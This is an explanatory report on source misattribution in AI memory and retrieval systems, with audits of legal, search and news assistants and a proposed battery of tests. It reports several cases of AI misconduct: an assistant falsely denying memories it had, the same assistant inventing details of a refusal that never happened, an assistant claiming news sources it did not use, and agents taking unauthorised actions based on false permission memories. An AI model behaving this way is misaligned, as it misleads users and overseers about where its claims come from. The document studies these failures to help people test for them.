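Permissions allow a stricter test because a person either had the authority to grant one or did not. Cerruti and colleagues used seven models to write memories and two others to act on them, in scenarios from purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When a memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the agent carried it out in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the agent did so in one of 390 trials. The agents almost always followed their memories, so the errors came from writing and updating them.

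Some memories treated a statement from someone without authority as a change in permissions. Others missed a real change, such as a withdrawal, and left an old permission in place. The researchers tried four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Unauthorised actions | Legitimate actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a permission only if every source it cites is valid and had authority | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
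| Have the model log each change and let a program work out the current permissions | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Instruct the model to record only permissions from an authorised person | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history at regular intervals | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

(The starting figures differ because the last two rows give the three fields equal weight.)

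The first safeguard is the closest to a strict rule about provenance. It stopped about 16 more of every 100 unauthorised requests, but it also blocked about 40 more of every 100 legitimate ones. Many of these legitimate requests were blocked because a valid permission also cited a colleague who had no authority to grant it, and the filter deleted the whole record. In finance, the agent carried out only 28% of legitimate actions.

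Some false permissions also passed the filter because the memory correctly cited someone with authority but misstated what that person had allowed or for how long.

The second safeguard relies on a program to apply each change correctly, but a model still has to notice and log it. If the model missed a new permission, the agent refused legitimate work, and if it missed a withdrawal, the old permission stayed in force. The third safeguard worked well in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%. The main problem there was that real changes weren't being saved, and the safeguard's instruction led to more badly formed updates that the software rejected.

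Rebuilding the memory from the full history gave the best results, but the model had to read up to three times as much text. The developer also has to keep the original history, and the benefits can disappear quickly. In a small purchasing test, 2.5% of unauthorised requests succeeded when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% succeeded when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

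An agent can also check its memory against a separate record before it acts. When Kwon gave three models an official directory that contradicted the false memory, they made no wrong approvals and did not need to refer any decisions to a person. The directory was always correct in this test. If its entries had come from the same conversations as the memory, both records could have contained the same colleague's mistake.

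## Errors of source in deployed products

Audits of commercial products can show that source errors reach users, but they can rarely show which step caused them, because most auditors, like users, see only the answer and its citations. Researchers who build their own test can inspect the memory store and see where a speaker's name or doubts were lost.

### Legal research tools in 2024

The Stanford test in *Hallucination-Free?* ran between March and May 2024 and is now dated, but it shows in detail what source errors look like in a real product. The researchers put 202 questions to three legal tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked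 for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The team graded the answers by hand for correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is true and relevant to the question, and a correct answer is grounded if the documents it cites support it. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, and it is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is misgrounded, meaning that it is true but attributed to the wrong source. The team counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They classed a correct answer with no citation as incomplete, because it contained no false claim about a source. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

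Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for error. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's guides for practitioners, hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions. When it responded, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. GPT-4, without a database, hallucinated more often overall than any of the three, so retrieval helped.

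These figures include incorrect answers of every kind, so they are not rates of source misattribution. They also don't describe ordinary use, because the team chose hard questions to test vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

### Real documents with the wrong origin

In its answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI was wrong about who wrote a document. In other examples, a tool had a relevant document but confused the people whose words or actions the document described. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the game's maker and the defendant, that it would recognise those rights.

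In another answer, the tool said that a federal appeals court had found a section of the criminal code unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court had rejected the argument. Such errors are easy to make with court opinions because judges usually set out each side's case, and often a lower court's reasoning, before they give their own view. A sentence taken from the middle of an opinion may therefore state the opposite of what the court decided.

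Westlaw's tool also credited a holding to the wrong level of court. In a case about interest on lawyers' trust accounts, a panel of judges from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that using clients' interest for charity automatically counted as taking their property. The full court then overruled the panel on that issue. The tool stated the panel's holding correctly but attributed it to the full court.

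Some errors presented outdated information as current. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a rule on searching cars as current law and cited as support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled the rule.

A statement that looks invented may have a real source. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The researchers think the content came from a 1996 court decision the search had retrieved. If so, the tool attributed a judge's statement to the Rules. Someone who checked only the Rules would mistake this misattribution for a fabrication.

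### The vendors' objections and later evidence

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study, published in May 2024, had tested the wrong product. It said the tool meant for research into cases and statutes was Westlaw's, not Ask Practical Law AI. The complaint was fair, but the researchers told LawSites, a legal technology blog, that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. The company then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

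Jeffrey Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal business, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He said the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", and that a new version released in late April addressed many of the problems they found. The definition matters most for source errors, because if only invented documents count as hallucinations, the answers about *Second Life* and the trust accounts contain none.

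By 2026, the main objection to the results was their age. Charlotin calls the study "old and outdated" and says that current tools are much better, but he also rejects the view that retrieval or any other technique has ended hallucination. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also notes that the test predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. It quotes a complaint from the blog Legal AI World that the vendors answered the study with internal data they had not made public.

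The same article describes a more recent case, *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026. A federal appeals court found that a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left it to his staff to check the AI's work. A false quotation is source misattribution only if its words come from another document, and these quotations may have been invented. A single brief also cannot establish how often the current product makes such errors.

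### Search tools asked only for the source

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested AI search tools by giving them a passage of genuine text and asking only where it came from. *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

The testers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in total, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers had chosen excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, so an ordinary search engine could easily find the source.

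Together, the AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

The tools rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. A tool that confidently credits a real passage to the wrong publisher confabulates the passage's source, even if the only cause is a failed search.

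Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. It often made up a web address even when it had identified the article correctly. Copying the address from the search result would have prevented this mistake.

In other cases, the text was right but the credit was doubtful. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News for an article that Yahoo had republished from *USA Today*. The link leads to the text, but the citation is misleading about who reported the story.

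Few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt, and the testers ran each query only once, although the answers can change between attempts. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, which may explain why a tool could not find an article, but not why it confidently named a different one. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper let OpenAI's search program read its site and belonged to a group with an OpenAI partnership.

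### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out a larger audit with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries, and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 news questions that people commonly ask, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

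*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers to news questions. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, ahead of accuracy problems at 20%. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, but their rates of sourcing problems differed widely. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

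The sourcing category is broad, however, and includes answers with no sources at all; 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. A closer measure of misattribution is how often an assistant named a source that it had not linked to, or whose content users could not check. Gemini did this in 54% of its answers, and no other assistant did so in more than 4%. When asked how the recent Los Angeles fires started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News", the Canadian broadcaster. None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists found the statements in their coverage only in interviews with experts.

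The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. Each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by claiming to use those sources when it had not. Its rate could be much lower without that request. The result is still relevant because developers use similar instructions to keep a model to its documents.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. In one, ChatGPT reported that the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau had called the American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had paraphrased him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the error probably came from there, which would mean that ChatGPT credited Trudeau with a journalist's words.

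According to Germany's international broadcaster, DW (2025), the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, so the differences between assistants are unlikely to reflect favouritism. But the journalists may have been stricter than other readers because they were judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's part of the new test, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51%, and Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%. Gemini's sourcing barely improved, and 47% of its answers still had a significant problem. The comparison is rough because the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Newer models have since replaced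 the ones they tested, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to today's products.

### Who said what

The journalists also collected examples, which EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts by type. In one of the clearest, ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT quoted the words accurately and cited the right article, but that article correctly attributed them to Zelensky's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

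Assistants often credited a news organisation with the views of people it had interviewed or reported on. Copilot attributed an Imperial College London researcher's claim about climate change and forest fires to an analysis by the German broadcaster ZDF. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own. Other answers left out the speaker. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, an opinion that a Czech politician had expressed in an interview.

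Other answers presented old information as current. In 2025, Copilot responded to a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Copilot also told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, even though the same answer gave the date of his death.

In one answer, Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to a shared Gemini conversation, presenting text that Gemini had generated as if it were independent evidence. The agents in Cerruti and colleagues' experiment made a similar error when they treated their own log entries as proof that someone had given permission.

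These are selected examples, and the EBU does not say how common each type is. They show that users of four widely used products received such errors, and that the errors were not limited to long documents or obscure subjects.

### Which step failed

The minister's quotation shows how hard it is to trace an error from outside. The cited article was correct, so the mistake arose between the article and the answer. The search software may have split the article and separated the quotation from the speaker's name, or the model may have had the whole article and misread it, and the user would see the same answer either way.

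The Stanford researchers had slightly more to go on, because the legal products listed the documents they had retrieved. They did not show which passages the model had received. By comparing the documents with the answers, the researchers estimated how often each of four causes had contributed to a hallucination:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
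| The source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court or a later case had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread the text or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

(Some columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination can have several causes.)

If these estimates are right, better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. It would have helped Westlaw's tool much less, because that tool often retrieved relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. That counts against Shi's suggestion that fixing retrieval would stop a model from making things up. But *Hallucination-Free?* presents these only as likely explanations, and says the products are too closed for outsiders to identify a single point of failure.

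Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. The researchers suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's own system had flagged as bad law, though only the company could confirm this. If they are right, a safeguard against bad citations removed the link that could have shown the reader that the case was overruled.

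### A system that denied its own memories

Assistants also make the reverse error and deny having a source that they do have. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked about an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity said that NRK had not covered it and instead offered other search results, which included links to NRK.

A developer who runs a personal assistant with an external memory store has documented a similar denial. Full records are available because the developer saves everything the model receives on each call. On 22 August 2026, the developer mentioned having completed a course on AI safety and wondered whether the assistant already knew. The assistant replied that it had not known and had no memory of earlier conversations. But its context window contained the developer's message from six days earlier about finishing the course, with a label identifying the speaker.

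The model keeps nothing between calls, but the system had the memory and had supplied it to the model. When the assistant said that it was learning about the course for the first time, it gave a false account of where the information came from. About twenty hours later, without a prompt from the user, it referred to its retrieved memories and said that it and the user had discussed the matter before.

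The developer searched 88 calls that included retrieved memories for similar phrases, and found one real denial that any memories existed and one false match. The search could have missed denials worded differently, so one in 88 is a minimum for those calls, not an estimate of the usual rate. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) measured a related error, in which an answer contradicts the memories the system has just retrieved rather than denying that any exist. This happened in 0.4% to 1.4% of answers to 1,540 questions about long conversations, depending on the system's configuration.

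The same assistant had made the opposite mistake that morning. A logging program had recorded a refusal by the assistant that never took place. The assistant accepted this record as its own memory and invented further details.

The developer could see from the full prompt in the log that the search had worked when the assistant denied knowing about the course, but could not see what went wrong inside the model. The model may have overlooked a note at the end of a long prompt, treated inserted notes as something other than its own memory, or repeated a stock phrase that chatbots often use when asked what they remember. The developer could not rule out deliberate concealment, but considered it the least supported explanation. All four would produce the same denial, so telling them apart would take an experiment that varied the position and wording of the notes.

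## How to test a system for source misattribution

A tester who chooses what goes into a system's memory store knows where every item came from, so the methods psychologists use to score source tests also work for machines.

### Why answer accuracy is not enough

Most tests count correct answers, so a system that correctly says supplier B charges 45 euros gets full marks even if it cites supplier A's letter. If the system says that B charges 40 euros, the test records an error but not whether the system took the price from A's letter or made it up.

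*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tested a small model on 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document, and scored its answers and citations separately. The model answered 54% of the questions correctly. Its citations scored 72% on a measure that combines the share of cited documents that were right with the share of right documents that were cited. Strict marking of the answers may explain part of the gap, but the answer score alone would have been a poor guide to the quality of the citations.

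Tests of agent memory often don't cover where the memories came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did and why, compared two memory benchmarks and found that neither checks whether a stored item can be traced to its source or is still valid.

### Scoring content and origin separately

In a standard source test, people study items from two sources, such as words in a male or a female voice. They then see those items mixed with new ones and say whether each is old and, if so, which source it came from. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) distinguishes item memory, knowing that something is old, from source memory, knowing its origin. The source question can follow each item immediately or come in a separate block at the end. Volunteers in the study found the source question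 easier when it followed immediately. With an AI system, a tester can put each question to a fresh copy, so that no earlier answer is in the context window.

Suppose an agent's memory store holds 100 statements from a user and 100 inferences of its own. A tester mixes these with 100 new items and asks the agent to label each one. These invented results show how a system can look good on content and poor on origin:

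| True origin | Answered "user" | Answered "own inference" | Answered "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User statement | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Own inference | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| New item | 6 | 2 | 92 |

To score content, the tester ignores the difference between "user" and "own inference". The agent recognised 95 of the user's statements and 90 of its own inferences, a hit rate of 92.5%. It wrongly recognised 8 of the 100 new items, a false alarm rate of 8%. By this measure, the agent's memory is strong.

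The origin score covers only the old items that the agent recognised. The agent named the correct source for 80 of 95 user statements (84%) and 45 of 90 inferences (50%), an average of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing between two sources. It tended to answer "user", and did so for half of the inferences it recognised. In use, it would often tell people that they had said something it had only inferred.

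The mix of items also affects the score. If the same agent faced 180 user statements and 20 inferences, it would correctly identify the origin of 81% of the items it recognised, although its memory would be no better. A tester should therefore report each row separately.

### Separating memory from guessing

The 84% is also misleading, because an agent that tends to answer "user" will be right about many user statements by luck. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* makes this objection to the usual score, which is the share of recognised items that are attributed to the right source.

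Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, proposed a family of models that separate the two. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a widely used version in 1996. Its simplest form, which Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, has four probabilities:

- *D*, detection: the system knows that an old item is old, or that a new item is new.
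- *d*, source memory: it also knows the source of an old item it has detected.
- *b*, item guessing: when it has not detected an item, it guesses "old".
- *g*, source guessing: when it does not know the source, it guesses "user".

An agent can reach the answer "user" for a user's statement in three ways. It can detect the item and know its source, detect the item and guess the source, or guess both. Adding these gives the first line below, and the other two lines follow in the same way:

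P("user") = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*g* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

P("own inference") = *D*(1 − *d*)(1 − *g*) + (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*)

P("new") = (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*)

For the agent's own inferences, the *Dd* term moves to the second line. New items have no source, so *D* leads directly to the answer "new".

The invented table is simple enough to solve by hand. The agent called 7.5% of the old items new, so (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*) = 0.075. It called 8% of the new items old, so (1 − *D*)*b* = 0.08. Adding the two gives 1 − *D* = 0.155, which makes *D* about 0.85 and *b* about 0.52.

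Let *s* be the share of recognised old items whose source the agent really knew. For user statements, *s* + (1 − *s*)*g* = 80/95, and for inferences, (1 − *s*)*g* = 45/90. Subtracting gives *s* = 0.34, so *g* = 0.76. We can check *g* against the new items. The agent wrongly recognised eight of them and had to guess their source, and it chose "user" for six, or 75%.

The agent guessed a few of the recognised items correctly without detecting them. Correcting for these guesses raises the source memory figure to *d* = 0.342 × 0.925/0.845, or about 0.37. The four values reproduce every count in the table to within three.

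So the agent labelled 80 of the 100 user statements correctly, but it identified the source of only about 32 (*D* × *d*) without guessing. The other 48 or so correct labels were guesses of "user". With 100 items of each kind, the estimate of *d* is also imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.51.

Using the source answers for new items to correct those for old items does not work. *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* explains that the adjustment depends on how well the system detects items as well as on how it guesses.

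The model assumes that a system's memory of a source is either present or absent. The psychologist Kinchla criticised this all-or-nothing assumption and preferred signal detection theory, which treats memory as a matter of degree. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, the model's developers replied that most of his objections came from simpler yes/no recognition tests. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared the two approaches in five experiments and found them about equally valid as measuring tools.

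A tester can use either. Signal detection measures, in standard deviations, how well the agent separates the sources. The value is about 1.0 for the recognised items in the table, where 0 means the agent cannot separate them. Ranjan and colleagues used this measure in their delay test, but they included no new words, so the test cannot show whether a model would claim a source for something it had never seen.

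A test of confabulation needs a fourth answer, "I recognise this but cannot tell where it came from." Without it, an agent that cannot tell the source has to guess, and the tester cannot distinguish that guess from a false account the agent would have given anyway. Adding this answer requires an extra branch in the model.

### A battery of six tests

A source test measures what a system reports about its memories. Testers also need to know how its ordinary answers depend on the records, which they can learn by changing the records. The six tests below are proposals. Researchers have run versions of several, but mostly on bare models or for other purposes. The examples use the firm with two suppliers, and the results help test the support claim, that a system cannot say what its store does not support.

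| Test | Control | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the source labels | The same letters with their true labels, and with no labels | The supplier in the answer changes with the label, and without labels the system says it cannot tell | The answer keeps the old supplier, or names one without a label |
| Remove the cited document | An unchanged rerun, and a run without an unrelated letter | The system says it has no record | It repeats the price or still cites the letter |
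| Change a fact in the document | The original document, and no document at all | The answer gives the new fact, or reports a conflict | The answer gives the old fact and cites the changed document |
| Make facts outdated | Facts that never change | The answer gives the latest value | The answer gives an earlier value as current |
| Ask about a related fact never stored | A stored fact, and an unrelated fact never stored | The system answers only the question about the stored fact | It answers with another supplier's details |
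| Increase load and delay | A small store, and an equal amount of unrelated text | False attributions do not increase, though omissions may | False attributions increase as similar records accumulate |

One clear failure refutes the claim that a system cannot misattribute a source, but no number of successes can prove it. If a system passes 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. To test the weaker claim that retrieval reduces confabulation, the tester has to ask the same questions with and without the memory store and compare the confabulation rates.

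#### Swapping the labels

The tester gives the system two letters, one offering a part for 40 euros and the other for 45, then swaps the suppliers' names and leaves everything else unchanged. A system that uses the names will also swap the suppliers in its answer.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) used a careful version of this design to study which sources agents favour when they choose between items. Each item appeared under both its true source and the other source, and in both positions. The experimenters also replaced any mention of the source in the text, because a model could otherwise recognise the true source despite the new label. The design could also be used to test memory for sources, but this is only a proposal.

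Testers could also compare different kinds of memory store. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a store that records each item's source role in a structured form rather than in running text. This store improved results on two memory benchmarks, but swapping the role labels would show more directly whether the model uses them.

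#### Removing the cited document

If an answer depends on supplier B's letter, it should change when the letter is gone. Faizan and Alharthi remove one document at a time, generate a new answer, and measure how much the wording and the citations change. They then sort the documents into four groups:

| | Removal changes the output | Removal changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
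| **Not cited** | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In one example, the citations passed the usual check, yet one cited document had little influence on the output and seven uncited ones changed it. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the cut-off for "influential" depends on the median for each question, so about half of the documents will normally count as influential whatever the model does. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten documents it needs eleven runs per question, and Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for their full set of questions.

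When removing a document doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. If two letters give the same price, for example, removing either one may leave the answer the same even if the model read both. Abbas and colleagues found that measures based on removing passages were only slightly to moderately better than chance at identifying answers that came from a model's weights. The test is therefore most informative when the tester invents a fact, so that the model cannot have learned it in training, and puts it in only one document.

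Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt, and reran all 354 original prompts to measure this variation. Only changes larger than those between reruns are evidence that an article affected the answer.

#### Changing a fact

A tester can change a fact in a stored document, so that the model has to give either the original value or the altered one. If the tester removes the document instead, the model can still reproduce the fact from another source. Abbas and colleagues ran the altered-fact test with years, and it is the best-developed of the six tests. For a legal system, a tester might change the year of a well-known decision throughout the stored copy, including the title.

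Running the model without documents tests which facts it can produce from its weights alone. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the six models could produce the original value without documents for 33% to 84% of the claims they had taken from their weights, and for 10% to 60% of the claims they had taken from the passages. A model's ability to produce a fact without documents therefore does not show that it took the fact from its weights when documents were available.

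The test prompt also needs to match the product's. When Abbas and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to four, the share of claims that came from the model's weights rose from 5.4% to 12.6%. The number of retrieved passages made no measurable difference.

Researchers also looked for a way to detect these claims without editing the documents. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the documents. These methods did clearly better than chance, but at best fewer than half of the claims they flagged had come from the model's weights, so for now testers have to edit the documents.

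#### Making facts outdated

Time is part of a memory's source, so a system that reports last year's price as today's has made a source error. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) of Thomson Reuters tested 39 models for this kind of error. They gave each model a long list that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism". They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. The list was the same in both cases, so any difference in the results came from the question.

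When each category had three values, the models gave the latest one correctly 94% of the time. With 300 values, they did so only 3% of the time, compared with 25% for the first value. The errors are especially relevant to the developers' argument:

| Kind of error | When asked for the first value | When asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Gave another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
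| Gave a value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Gave a value that was never in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |

(The remaining errors were near matches.)

The models almost never invented a value. In more than half of their errors about the latest value, they gave real content from the wrong time, which a check for invented content would miss. An earlier study, *Unable to Forget* (2025), found that values from outside the list became much more common after many updates, so invention may not be this rare for every model and task.

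Models differed greatly. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values but 22 for latest values, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

Chattaraj and Raj also show why testers should repeat the test with new lists. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest value in any one session tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, so a single run could greatly overstate or understate a model's accuracy.

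These models had the whole list in their context windows. To test a memory store, the tester would enter the changes in separate conversations and question the system after each one. Some facts should stay the same. Otherwise, a system could pass by always reporting the newest item on a subject, without keeping track of anything.

#### Asking about something never stored

The store contains supplier A's delivery time and supplier B's price, and the tester asks for supplier B's delivery time. This question is a lure, like the missing theme word in the word-list experiments. The unrelated control question might be about the office cat.

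If the system answers both questions, that suggests a general habit of filling gaps. If it declines the question about the cat but gives A's delivery time as B's, that suggests it confuses similar records. Zindulka and colleagues also used new items on both familiar and unfamiliar topics, partly so that volunteers could not answer from the topic alone. The question about a stored fact is essential because a system that declines every question would pass the rest of the test.

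#### Increasing load and delay

Stored records do not decay on their own, so waiting a week makes no difference unless the software deletes, summarises or downgrades old ones. However, the system usually accumulates other records over time, so a tester should vary the number of later conversations separately from the number of similar records.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that allows this. The benchmark simulates 50 to 200 sessions with an agent and can add different distractions, including other people's values for the same attribute and conversations on the same topic that contain no value. For the firm, these would be other suppliers' prices and general talk about parts. If errors increase only with other suppliers' prices, the cause is confusion between records, not the amount of text.

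Their measure of interference counts only facts still in the store, which separates confusion from loss. Partway through some runs, they also replaced the model that maintained the memory. After the change, memories that a model rewrote lost facts they had previously kept, while stores that agents searched were almost unaffected. An operator who changes the model should therefore repeat the battery of tests.

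### Finding the step that failed

Once a test reveals a false attribution, the developer needs to know whether the system lost the source when it wrote the record, failed to find the record, or misused it. Zhu and colleagues locate the problem by running the same questions under three conditions:

1. The system works normally.
2. A perfect search step supplies the relevant records from the system's own store.
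3. The model receives the relevant parts of the original conversations, bypassing both the store and the search.

In conditions 2 and 3 the model also receives the competing values, without any indication of which is right. In another invented example, a system attributes 62% of prices to the right supplier in condition 1, 70% in condition 2 and 91% in condition 3. Better search would raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, and better writing by another 21. The remaining 9 points are errors the model makes even when given the original text.

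If the agent stored only "the supplier offers the part at 40 euros", even a perfect search would return just that note, and the model could not tell which supplier made the offer. The original letter would identify the supplier. Zhu and colleagues caution that these differences indicate the best place for a repair but are not the only way to divide up the causes.

A fourth condition can separate the remaining errors by cause. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which tests whether assistants act on users' preferences, gives the model the relevant conversation and, if it still fails, a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". The equivalent here would be "Supplier B's letter of 5 March offers the part at 45 euros." If the model succeeds only with this sentence, it had trouble extracting the source from the letter. If it still names supplier A, it has failed to use a source stated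 outright.

Outsiders can test a closed product by asking follow-up questions, even though they cannot replace its parts. *MemDerive* (2026) breaks a question into the facts it depends on and asks for each one directly. If a product names the wrong supplier as having the lowest price but correctly reports both suppliers' prices when asked, it has the facts but failed to combine them. If it cannot report one of the prices, it failed to store or find that fact.

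Asking a model to diagnose its own failure is less reliable. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a first attempt in which a model read the full record of each failed answer and identified the faulty step. It identified the answering step in 74% of cases, and the resulting repairs worked no better than answering again (32% against 31%). A version that checked one step at a time repaired 60% of the failed answers.

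In one of its examples, the researchers deleted a figure from a stored note, leaving only the statement that a warehouse's position cut delivery times "by a significant amount". The system repeated this phrase, and the model detected no error in a single reading because the answer matched the note. Only a separate check against the original conversation revealed that the figure was missing from the note.

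Because the researchers had made the deletion themselves, they knew the correct diagnosis. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) plants faults systematically, for instance by emptying the search results at a chosen step and letting the agent continue. A fault may not cause a visible mistake until several steps later, so without a planted fault, nobody can be sure whether a late problem is the original fault or a consequence of an earlier one.

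### What can make the results misleading

#### Automatic judges

Testers often use a language model to mark answers, because a set of tests like this can produce thousands of them. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the automatic checker missed the claims taken from one model's weights and gave them a higher average support score (0.33) than claims that came from the cited passage (0.21).

Source labels can also bias a model acting as a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models gave selections of matching quality an average score of 4.9 when they were labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when they were labelled as another's. The real origin made no difference. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had 14 models choose between literary passages, and they picked the AI-written one 25.8 percentage points more often when it was labelled as human.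 A model that grades a label-swap test may therefore respond to the swap itself.

Testers can avoid the problem by asking for names, dates and prices, which a simple program can compare with an answer key. Zhu and colleagues score their whole benchmark this way. These programs can still make mistakes. Abbas and colleagues' program once matched the year "1982" inside "1982-83" and misclassified the answer.

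Human annotators are a useful but imperfect check. Three annotators classified 120 answers from Abbas and colleagues' study, and each pair agreed on only 75% to 81% of them. Most of their disagreements with the program involved answers that repeated the altered fact while objecting that the source looked wrong. The annotators tended to classify these as answers from the model's own knowledge.

#### Training on the test

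A model's training data may include published tests. The word lists that omit *sleep* have appeared in psychology papers for decades, so a model that rejects *sleep* may be drawing on those papers instead of its stored record of the list. New lists would remove that advantage.

For the other tests, a program can invent new suppliers, prices and dates for every run. Chattaraj and Raj drew each list at random from a pool of several hundred values per category. Developers could still train a system to recognise the form of the test, so testers could hide some of the questions in ordinary work, such as a request to draft an order to the cheaper supplier.

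#### Reports that do not reflect use

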